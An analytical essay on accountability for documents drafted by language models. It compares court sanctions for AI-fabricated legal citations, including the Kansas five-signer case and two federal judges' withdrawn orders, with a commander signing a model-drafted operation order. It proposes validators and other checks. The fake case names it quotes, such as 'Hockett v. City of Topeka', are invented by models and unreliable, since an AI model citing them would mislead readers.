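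A 1993 amendment gave Marshall the result he wanted by making a law firm share responsibility for a violation by its partner, associate or employee, except in exceptional circumstances. The signer still has a personal duty, and courts still cite the 1989 decision for it. A court can therefore penalise both the lawyer who didn't check a document and the firm that gave him no time to check it. An army could copy this rule to avoid putting all the blame on the officer who adopts a draft.

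### From one brief to two thousand cases

The first well-known case about legal citations invented by a machine was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal court decided in June 2023. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for an injured airline passenger, had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and received several that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, and LoDuca did not check the cases. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on both men and their firm. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the judge found bad faith partly because the two lawyers had made misleading statements to him.

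Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that it grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in December. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and 2026 already had 361.

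Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Not all of these decisions imposed sanctions, and the count does not show how often lawyers file invented cases, because it leaves out fake citations that no court discussed. The rise may reflect wider use of language models, closer checking by opponents, or both. Still, lawyers have been reading about these penalties since 2023, and the penalties have not ended the problem.

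Most of the fines are small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. The largest, in an Oregon case, was $110,204. Some of these figures include the other side's legal fees. The Oregon court objected to a correction that removed the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases were cited to support. Courts can also restrict a lawyer's work. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from practising before it for six months. Muyskens (2026), in *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations*, reports that a Massachusetts judge refused to reconsider removing a lawyer from a case.

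The client can suffer too. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. After he filed two more papers with false citations, Judge Failla entered judgment against his client by default. She later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. He had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The judge did not accept the machine reviews as a substitute for reading the cases, which is relevant to any headquarters that plans to have one model check another's order.

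Courts disagree about whether carelessness is enough to sanction a lawyer. Judge Failla, in New York, held that she had to find bad faith because she had raised the matter herself. A Kansas court that also acted on its own initiative used the ordinary test of what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so an honest lawyer who forgot to check would be safer in New York.

### Five signatures on one brief

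*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), from the federal district court in Kansas, is the most useful decision for a headquarters because Judge Julie Robinson had to divide the blame among five signers. Lexos was suing the retailer Overstock over patents on changing a cursor's appearance. One of its lawyers, Sandeep Seth, had thirty years' experience and was caring for a dying mother and aunt. He used ChatGPT to find cases for a brief defending an expert witness. In one request, he told it to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's motion.

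The brief cited *Hockett v. City of Topeka* twice and quoted from it, but no such case exists. The case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had handled herself.

She found that all five signers had violated Rule 11, although only Seth knew about ChatGPT. The violation was failing to confirm that the cases existed and supported the argument, not using ChatGPT. She set each man's penalty according to what he had done. Minnesota Lawyer's *Kansas federal judge penalizes 5 lawyers for AI-generated fake legal citations* (2026) reports that the fines ranged from $1,000 to $5,000, and Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* gives most of the individual amounts.

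| Signer | His part in the brief | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Wrote it with ChatGPT and did not check the citations | $5,000, and he had to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Did not read it | $3,000, and he had to file an account of his firm's checking procedures |
| Kenneth Kula, senior lawyer | Did not read it, and was abroad on holiday when it was filed | $3,000 |
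| David Cooper, local lawyer | Read all of it on the day it was due but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell, junior lawyer | Made minor edits and was not expected to review the argument | None |

The scale of penalties seems fair. Cooper read the brief and missed the errors, but he paid less than the two men who hadn't read it at all. Robinson pointed out that those two could simply have avoided the risk by not signing. Doell was in what she called an "untenable position", since he could hardly second-guess a much more senior lawyer. She still found that he had broken the rule, but she did not punish him. The court took care not to make him the kind of scapegoat Elish had described.

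The case also shows that extra signatures can add little. Cooper relied on Seth and Doell, Doell left the law to Seth, and Joe and Kula relied on everyone else. Joe's firm prohibited the use of AI, but Seth belonged to a different firm. An operation order initialled by five staff sections may have the same problem if each section assumed that another had checked the grid references.

Courts and military headquarters divide responsibility for a document differently. Kula had been working on a separate motion, but he answered for this brief because his name was on it. In a headquarters, the G-6 answers for communications, and nobody expects him to check the medical annex. The military arrangement is more realistic for a sixty-page order, as long as each page has someone responsible for it.

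### Judges and their clerks

Rule 11 covers papers that people present to a court, so it does not apply to a judge's own orders. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion refusing to dismiss an investors' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, defence lawyers reported errors in the opinion, which Grassley (2025) listed in a letter to the judge. They included quotations that the defendants denied making and others that did not appear in the decisions cited. Neals withdrew the opinion. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that he issued a corrected one in late August, with the same result.

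On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order that stopped the state from enforcing a ban on diversity programmes in public schools, News From The States reported. He replaced the order three days later. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later said the original order named people who were not parties to the case and referred to sworn statements by people who appeared nowhere in it.

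In October, both judges answered Grassley's questions in letters to the office that administers the federal courts. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or disclosure. He had banned such tools only orally, so he put the ban in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and he attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight". A second clerk now reviews every draft before Wingate sees it, and staff attach printed copies of every cited case to the final draft.

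Wingate's remedy, which has clerks print the cases they cite, is probably better than a written ban on using models. A clerk can't print a case that doesn't exist, so the check catches invented cases even if someone secretly uses a model. A written ban is clearer than an oral one, but the intern had also broken the law school's policy, so a clearer rule might not have been enough.

Both judges said that an early draft had gone out without the usual review. Neither said whether he had read the draft before it went out, although The Washington Times (2025) reported that both had signed the final rulings. Their explanation is plausible, and any office that uses these tools runs the same risk. A model's first draft can look ready to sign, so somebody has to mark it as unfinished.

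The two judges describe the missed review in almost the same words in their letters, including the statement that the draft "should have never been docketed". They wrote from different states a day apart, so they probably worked from a common draft.

In a Senate speech, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley accepted that the staff members' actions explained the errors but said this did not matter. He argued that a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a junior, and that judges' names go on their orders, so "the buck stops with them". The same rule applies to commanders. But neither judge faced a fine like the ones lawyers pay, and each said only that he had taken appropriate action over the staff member's conduct.

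### The prosecutor who drafted the judge's order

A Georgia murder case is even closer to Lerch's system. American judges often ask one side's lawyer to draft the order they intend to issue. Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence after a jury convicted her of murder, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI software to help draft the order denying her request. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the trial judge issued the order as drafted, including its false citations.

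In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and admonished both her and the district attorney's office. The court cancelled the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. It did not penalize the judge who had signed the original, but advised trial courts generally to review proposed orders carefully because software may have written them. The justices left any discipline to other bodies.

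Two justices objected to admonishing the office. They agreed that the district attorney was ultimately responsible for her staff, but thought she had to be able to trust them to work professionally, and she had already disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The majority answered that Leslie had filed the papers on behalf of the office. Like the two justices, the judges in the High Command case gave commanders room to rely on responsible subordinates. In both courts the signer relied on a person, and no judge in these cases treated the software as a subordinate who could be trusted in that way.

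### Where the comparison fails

These errors were found because someone outside the drafter's office read the documents. In Kansas, Overstock's lawyers gave the court a table of the false citations, but Robinson did not learn of the problem until she reviewed the motions months later. Defence lawyers found the errors in the New Jersey case and asked for a correction in the Mississippi case. Grassley worried that nobody would have noticed if the parties had been too poor to hire good lawyers.

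A military order has no opposing counsel to look for its mistakes. The enemy may never see it, and would not report the mistakes if he did. The battalions that receive it have an even stronger reason than a lawyer to find errors, because those errors could kill their own soldiers. But they see mainly the parts that concern them and may have only a few hours to check them. Secrecy also makes a public list of bad orders unlikely, so other headquarters learn less from each failure.

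Courts can also usually undo the damage. Under Rule 11, an opponent must normally give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct a paper before asking the court for sanctions. Georgia's justices were able to cancel the order in Payne's case almost eight months after the trial judge issued it. By contrast, if an error in a division's order for a Friday river crossing causes its artillery to shell its own soldiers, a correction on Saturday comes too late to help them.

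The errors in these cases were also unusually easy to prove. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists. A staff can check a phase line against the higher headquarters' order in much the same way, but it can't check a judgment about risk like that. If experienced lawyers with a professional duty to check let invented cases through, officers are unlikely to do better with errors that take judgment to find.

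Rule 11's standard might still suit a headquarters, because what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. A commander's signature alone does not show what was checked, but the adopting officer could add a line to the staff's copy listing what he had compared with its source and what he had not had time to check. The chief of staff could also have one officer act as opposing counsel, with two hours before the signature to look for errors in the draft.

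## Does a language model differ in kind from a human staff officer?

A language model differs in kind from a staff officer in at least one way, because nobody can hold it accountable for what it writes. Many of the other differences, such as how often it makes mistakes or asks a question, are matters of degree and change with the software. Writers disagree on how much this matters to a commander. Some think it makes no difference, because signing the text makes it the commander's own, whoever wrote it. Others think it is decisive, that comparing a tool with an officer makes no sense, or that everything depends on who reads the draft before the commander signs.

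### A clinic on the wrong side of the line

Suppose a division's order sets a no-fire area with a radius of 500 metres around a village clinic, which is 800 metres north of Phase Line Oak. Guns and aircraft may not fire into the area without the division's permission, except in self-defence. The brigade's draft order repeats all of this correctly, except that it places the clinic 800 metres south of the line.

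The centres of the two circles are 1,600 metres apart, so the circles don't overlap. The protected area is an empty field, and the brigade may shell the clinic with patients inside. The sentence looks fine because the clinic and the phase line both exist and the distances are right. An invented item would be easier to catch, because a search would fail to find it, while a search for the clinic would succeed. One of the Army's doctrine writers told Task & Purpose that the models he uses most often invent sources, such as a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones, and his staff then discover that no such article exists.

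A model could realistically make this mistake, but so could a tired captain. The tools at Fort Polk inverted phase lines, and *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) criticises a military system called Donovan for lacking geospatial reasoning.

### The signature belongs to the commander either way

The simplest position is that nothing essential changes when a model drafts the document. Lerch's chief makes the words his own by signing them, whoever wrote them. Commanders have always signed the work of officers they barely knew, some of them careless. If the brigade commander signs the order with the clinic on the wrong side, he is accountable for where the guns then fire, whether a captain or a model wrote the sentence.

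Lieutenant Colonel Champion tells officers to coach a model as they would a junior officer, a sergeant or a trusted co-worker, by supplying context and correcting its work over several rounds. He reminds them that "the product still has your name on it". In an article by Breaking Defense (2023), experts from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, said that a knowledgeable person should check a model's plan, just as any human writer needs an editor. They added that checking a plan takes much less time than writing one from scratch.

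Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* also offers philosophical support for this position. It argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a responsibility gap. The clinic fits this description quite well, since the commander, the officer who put the draft forward, the officer who approved the tool and the company that sold it could all bear some of the blame.

Champion is right about who is accountable, but the comparison with an editor makes checking sound too easy. An editor can improve a sentence without repeating the writer's research. To discover that the clinic is north of the line, somebody has to open the division's order and look at a map, as a human drafter would have done before writing the sentence. So some of the time the model saves is time a captain would have spent learning where the clinic was. Crispin Burke, a retired helicopter pilot, finds in *GenAI.mil*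 (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that ChatGPT can turn nothing into a 70 percent product in seconds, but that getting from 95 to 100 percent takes considerable effort, and that users need to know the subject well to catch what it makes up.

### Nobody can take a model's word

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly answer for an autonomous weapon's crimes, and he has since extended his argument to what machines write. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion as an act. The speaker commits himself to defending the claim with reasons and to behaving as if it were true, and other people can blame him if he was careless. Brandom's example of someone who doesn't make this commitment is a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child can't really mean what he says, because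 he isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run.

The argument then holds that only someone who can be responsible for an act can assert a claim, and that machines can't be responsible for anything. A machine's output is therefore not testimony, and it gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything until one or more people accept responsibility for it. If a model wrongly writes that the clinic is south of Phase Line Oak, nobody has vouched for that falsehood yet, whereas a captain who wrote the same sentence would have.

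Sparrow and Flenady's own explanation of why machines can't be responsible is that we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine him feeling remorse. They say we tell remorse from mere irritation by a person's face, voice and body, so if somebody claimed that something like a filing cabinet was sorry, we couldn't find out whether it was true. They admit that this explanation is controversial. But the argument about testimony works with any other reason for thinking that machines can't be responsible, and they point out that nearly everyone who writes on the subject agrees that machines can't be.

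Military writers have reached similar conclusions without drawing on philosophy. Canter, the Pentagon planner, calls AI tools "fundamentally not responsible entities" and fears a government that learns to say "the computer did it". Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that good staff officers "own" a problem, meaning they treat it as if the outcome affected them personally. *The Vulnerability Gap*, from the Centre for Technomoral Futures, takes its name from a related idea of the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, who worry about an imbalance between automated systems and the people they affect. The clinic is an example, since one word could kill the patients there and the model that generated it has nothing to lose.

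The captains who planned at Fort Polk write for the Modern War Institute that command functions such as accepting risk and signing orders are "nondelegable to machines". This rule distinguishes a model from a staff officer as well as from a commander. Although staff officers don't command, a commander can let a trusted major sign for him because the major will have to account for how he used the authority, which a model can't do.

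Sparrow and Flenady probably go too far when they deny that a machine's output gives any reason for belief on its own. If a headquarters had checked 500 of a model's annexes and found one misplaced area, its commander would have a good reason to believe the next annex. They could fairly reply that people checked those annexes and stand behind the count, but the commander learns from the record only how often the drafts are right. A captain who says "I plotted the clinic myself" gives him a reason to trust the annex's sentence about the clinic, which he needs when his guns are about to fire nearby.

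### The model as an instrument

Others think a model should not be compared with a staff officer at all, because it is a tool. Sparrow and Flenady quote the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote that algorithms are "nothing but tools" and that people are fully responsible for the tools they make and use. They also quote the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who would treat damage by a robot like damage by any other tool, as ordinarily the operator's fault but possibly the manufacturer's if the tool was badly made.

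ClearanceJobs' *AI is a lot like a mediocre grad student* compares AI to its author's table saw, which makes him much faster at building furniture but can do a lot of damage. He says that people who don't check their work can't blame the tool. On this view, the officer who adopts a model's draft is its drafter. The captain chose the tool, gave it the division's order and put the result forward, so he is as much the author of "south" as if he had typed it himself.

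This way of assigning blame is attractive because it always leads to a person and gives him no excuse, but it is less convincing as a description of what happened. A saw cuts where the carpenter pushes the wood, but the captain did nothing to move the clinic. The model was not necessarily badly made either, since such programs normally make occasional errors. If every error counts as the operator's fault, he will answer for mistakes he had no realistic chance of finding.

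People also find it hard to keep thinking of a model as a tool. Gallitelli wants doctrine to describe AI as a tool, not a decision maker, and to set out the commander's duty to validate, question or reject what the AI produces. But a few paragraphs later, he wants AI agents to be "effective active members" of decision-making teams.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe a July 2025 war game at the US Army War College in which a team used Donovan, which ran GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised that the plan was flawed, but one still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and this is one remark from one game, but it suggests that officers will sometimes treat the tool as a colleague whose opinion counts.

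### The draft's route to the commander

Perhaps no comparison between a model and an officer can settle the question, because what a signer can rely on depends on how the headquarters handles the draft. A captain who copies last month's annex without reading it may be a worse source than one who uses a model and plots every no-fire area himself. The title of *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) is good advice, because a program that puts an officer's spoken plan into the right format and a program that writes a fires annex from the division's order are both called "AI", but a commander should not rely on them in the same way.

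Chapa and Cantu concluded from their trial with Marine students that a planning team has to change its structure to get much out of a model. They recommend set checkpoints, such as mission analysis and risk assessment, at which the team must bring in the model's output, and workflows in which officers compare it with their own analysis. Their aim was better planning, but the comparison would also help with the question of who answers for a draft, because an officer who has done his own analysis has something to defend.

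U.S. Forces Japan provides the best example of a good arrangement. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) describes how he and other planners there had models define the command's roles and missions. Each version was tidy, but each broke down in a different place, usually because it put one role above the others. The planners used these failures to show their commander that no single scheme fitted, and recommended that he accept three roles with separate missions. Denzel thinks the same drafts would have been dangerous as finished plans, because a balanced plan hides the choices a commander should make.

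Gallitelli would vary the amount of human control with the situation. An operator would approve every critical decision in a confusing place such as a city, but would only supervise and veto in missile defence, where time is short. The software would also pass a decision to a person whenever its measure of uncertainty exceeded a set limit. That would help with the clinic only if the software measured some uncertainty about it, and the captains at Fort Polk found that their tools did not flag their own errors.

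An answer of "it depends on the arrangement" needs to specify what it depends on. The clinic example helps because the same wrong word can reach the commander in different ways.

### One wrong word in three headquarters

When a captain writes the annex himself, he has to read the division's order and find the clinic on the map. He can still write "south" by mistake, but he may notice when he rereads the sentence, because he can picture the place. The fire support officer may also catch the mistake during coordination, or the commander may catch it if he remembers the map. If the guns hit the clinic, an investigator can ask the captain how the mistake happened. His answer may be useful, for example if he used an outdated map overlay that other units are still using.

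When the captain adopts a model's draft, the same people read it after him, but he may never have looked for the clinic on the map. He will find the error only if he compares the draft with the division's order. Afterwards he can tell the investigator what he compared and how long he had, but he can't explain where "south" came from. The investigator can run the model again on the same documents and count how often its drafts change the clinic's location.

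A headquarters could also send the model's draft straight to the commander. Asia Times describes AI agents that draft plans and generate courses of action while a human in the loop issues commands faster, and Gallitelli summarises a proposal by Benjamin Jensen to use such agents to shrink staffs. With fewer officers, the commander may be the only person who reads the draft before he signs it. He would probably also lose the protection that the judges in the High Command case gave to commanders who relied on responsible subordinates.

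| Arrangement | Who could notice before the signature | Whom an investigator can question | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A captain writes the draft | The captain, the fire support officer, the commander | The captain, about how he came to write "south" | The captain for his mistake, the commander for the order |
| A captain adopts a model's draft | The same three, but the captain only if he opens the division's order | The captain, about what he checked | The captain for what a careful officer would have caught, whoever approved the tool and set the deadline, the commander for the order |
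| A model's draft goes straight to the commander | The commander | The commander, and whoever set up the system | The commander for the order and for trusting the draft, whoever set up the system for that decision |

In every case, the artillery battalion may still notice the error when it plots the area, but by then the order is in force.

The number of readers makes a large difference. If the captain, the fire support officer and the commander each have an independent 30 percent chance of missing the error, it gets past all three 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³). If only the commander reads the draft, it gets through 30 percent of the time, about eleven times as often. These figures are invented, and real readers are not independent, since each tends to trust the one before.

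A headquarters can also drift from one arrangement into another without anyone deciding to change. If a captain has forty minutes for sixty pages and initials them all, the paperwork shows that an officer adopted the draft, but the commander is in effect the first person to read it carefully. This is probably worse than openly sending the commander the raw draft, because he will read less carefully if he believes the captain has checked it.

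### What the disagreement comes down to

These writers all hold the commander accountable, not the model, but they disagree about what a commander relies on when he signs something he has not checked. Champion's advice works if somebody really checks the draft, and then it hardly matters who or what wrote it. Sparrow and Flenady are concerned with the pages that the signer accepts on somebody's word alone. There are many of these, because commanders sign the basic order and leave most of the annexes to specialists. A model's explanation can't replace an officer's word, because it often leaves out what changed the model's answer. But an officer's word is not always reliable either, as the study of American officers who signed false reports showed.

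The writers also disagree about whether an officer who adopts a draft becomes its author. Courts treat him as the author, at least when they assign blame, and the lawyers in the Kansas case could not avoid it by pointing to the colleague who had used ChatGPT. Evidence on how people work with drafts gives the idea less support. Hospital doctors changed less of a model's text than of their colleagues' text, and people who wrote with a one-sided assistant shifted towards its opinions. Treating the model as an instrument is therefore a better way to assign blame than to explain who did the thinking.

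Better software might remove some of the differences, but Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative models, by design, can't reason about situations without a precedent. Their evidence is an exercise in which Army students proposed American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan did not bring it up. An experienced facilitator noticed the omission. Because the students missed Taiwan too, the exercise is better evidence for the value of an experienced person than for a permanent limit on machines.

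A model's rate of asking questions is clearly not fixed, since in one experiment it roughly tripled with different software around the model. If a model misplaced a clinic only once in ten thousand orders, Champion's case would be much stronger, but Sparrow and Flenady's objection would stand because there would still be nobody to question about that mistake.

### What to require before a commander signs

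People who disagree about the theory tend to recommend similar safeguards. These safeguards all take time, and any of them can become a formality. Denzel has seen staffs acknowledge that nobody can automate judgment and still treat a coherent draft as a decision. He calls this acknowledgement "performative" and wants staffs to change their behaviour in ways that others can audit. A simple audit is to count the drafts that reviewers have sent back under each safeguard. If they have sent back none after six months, either the drafts had no faults or nobody is reading them.

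Under the Fort Polk captains' proposal for named validators, the fire support officer would check the no-fire areas. If an order has twenty of these and similar measures, comparing each with the division's order at a minute apiece would take him only twenty minutes, and he would very likely find the clinic. In the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, the safety auditor Heidy Khlaaf objects that a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation", since nobody could sift the thousands of data points behind some outputs. Her objection holds for a threat assessment based on a thousand reports, but not for a clinic whose position is on one page.

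The bigger risk is that each validator assumes somebody else has checked. Martínez Morán and Aznar Fernández-Montesinos, in *Military Leadership and Command Ethics*, warn against fragmented responsibility. They illustrate it with "That's not my department", a line about where rockets come down that they attribute to the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun but that comes from Tom Lehrer's comic song about him. The warning is still sound. The fire support officer might check the radius and assume that the medical officer had confirmed the location. It is safer to assign the fire support officer a specific comparison ("plot every no-fire area from the division's order") than a page to check.

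The captains also rightly call for version control. If the phase line moves after the validator has checked the annex, and a tool then regenerates it, the commander can't rely on the validator's initials for the new version. A headquarters with no officer who knows the subject has no validator to name, so it should not sign a model's draft on that subject.

An officer who adopts a draft as his own can sign it in seconds, but he needs much longer to do so responsibly. Reading alone takes about two hours for sixty pages of 500 words each, at 240 words a minute. The commander then has one person who has put the whole draft forward as his own and whom he can question about it. Sparrow and Flenady warn about holding people responsible for claims they have not asserted, which would happen if an officer signed sixty pages in a hurry. The officer should therefore be able to sign for only part of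 the draft, such as the no-fire areas but not the travel times, and to refuse without harming his career. Otherwise his signature will become another routine statement that everybody knows is untrue.

Wilcox and Metcalf remind planners that "the person, not the machine, will brief the plan and own the consequences". A commander could test whether an officer is ready to do so by having him put the order away and explain it at an unmarked map. Testing five officers for six minutes each would take half an hour of the commander's time, which is harder to get than anyone else's in the headquarters.

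Questioning an officer about an order tests its judgments much better than its facts. If the draft wrongly places the clinic to the south, an officer who learned its position from the draft will confidently repeat the error, and someone else in the room has to catch it. But if the commander asks what the brigade will do if an enemy mortar sets up beside the clinic, an officer who has only read the draft may have no answer. The test becomes a formality once the questions are predictable, because officers will rehearse the answers or have a model write them. It also favours good talkers, regardless of who wrote the draft.

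The captains would prohibit a model from writing the commander's intent "without explicit human validation". That exception nearly cancels the rule, since a commander who reads a model's version and nods has arguably validated it. Denzel offers a better reason for the commander to write it himself. No amount of data can settle which objective matters most, so somebody with authority has to choose, and models tend to give every objective equal weight in their plans. Writing a paragraph of intent might take the commander twenty minutes if he has already made up his mind, and trying to write it will show him if he hasn't.

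A commander's intent would not normally mention a single clinic. But if the commander writes that the clinic north of Oak must stay open, everyone who reads the annex can check it against his statement. This safeguard could easily become a formality if the staff drafts the intent paragraph with a model, in the commander's style, and he changes two words. One sign that he wrote the paragraph himself is that it names something the brigade is prepared to give up.

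The four safeguards would take a little over three hours if the headquarters did them one after another. The brigade at Fort Polk had about ten hours between the model's draft and the finished order, so it would have had time for all of them. A staff with an hour to issue a fragmentary order would not, but if that order moves a phase line or a no-fire area, the staff should keep the validator's comparison, which takes little time and is the only safeguard that reliably gets somebody to look at the division's order again.
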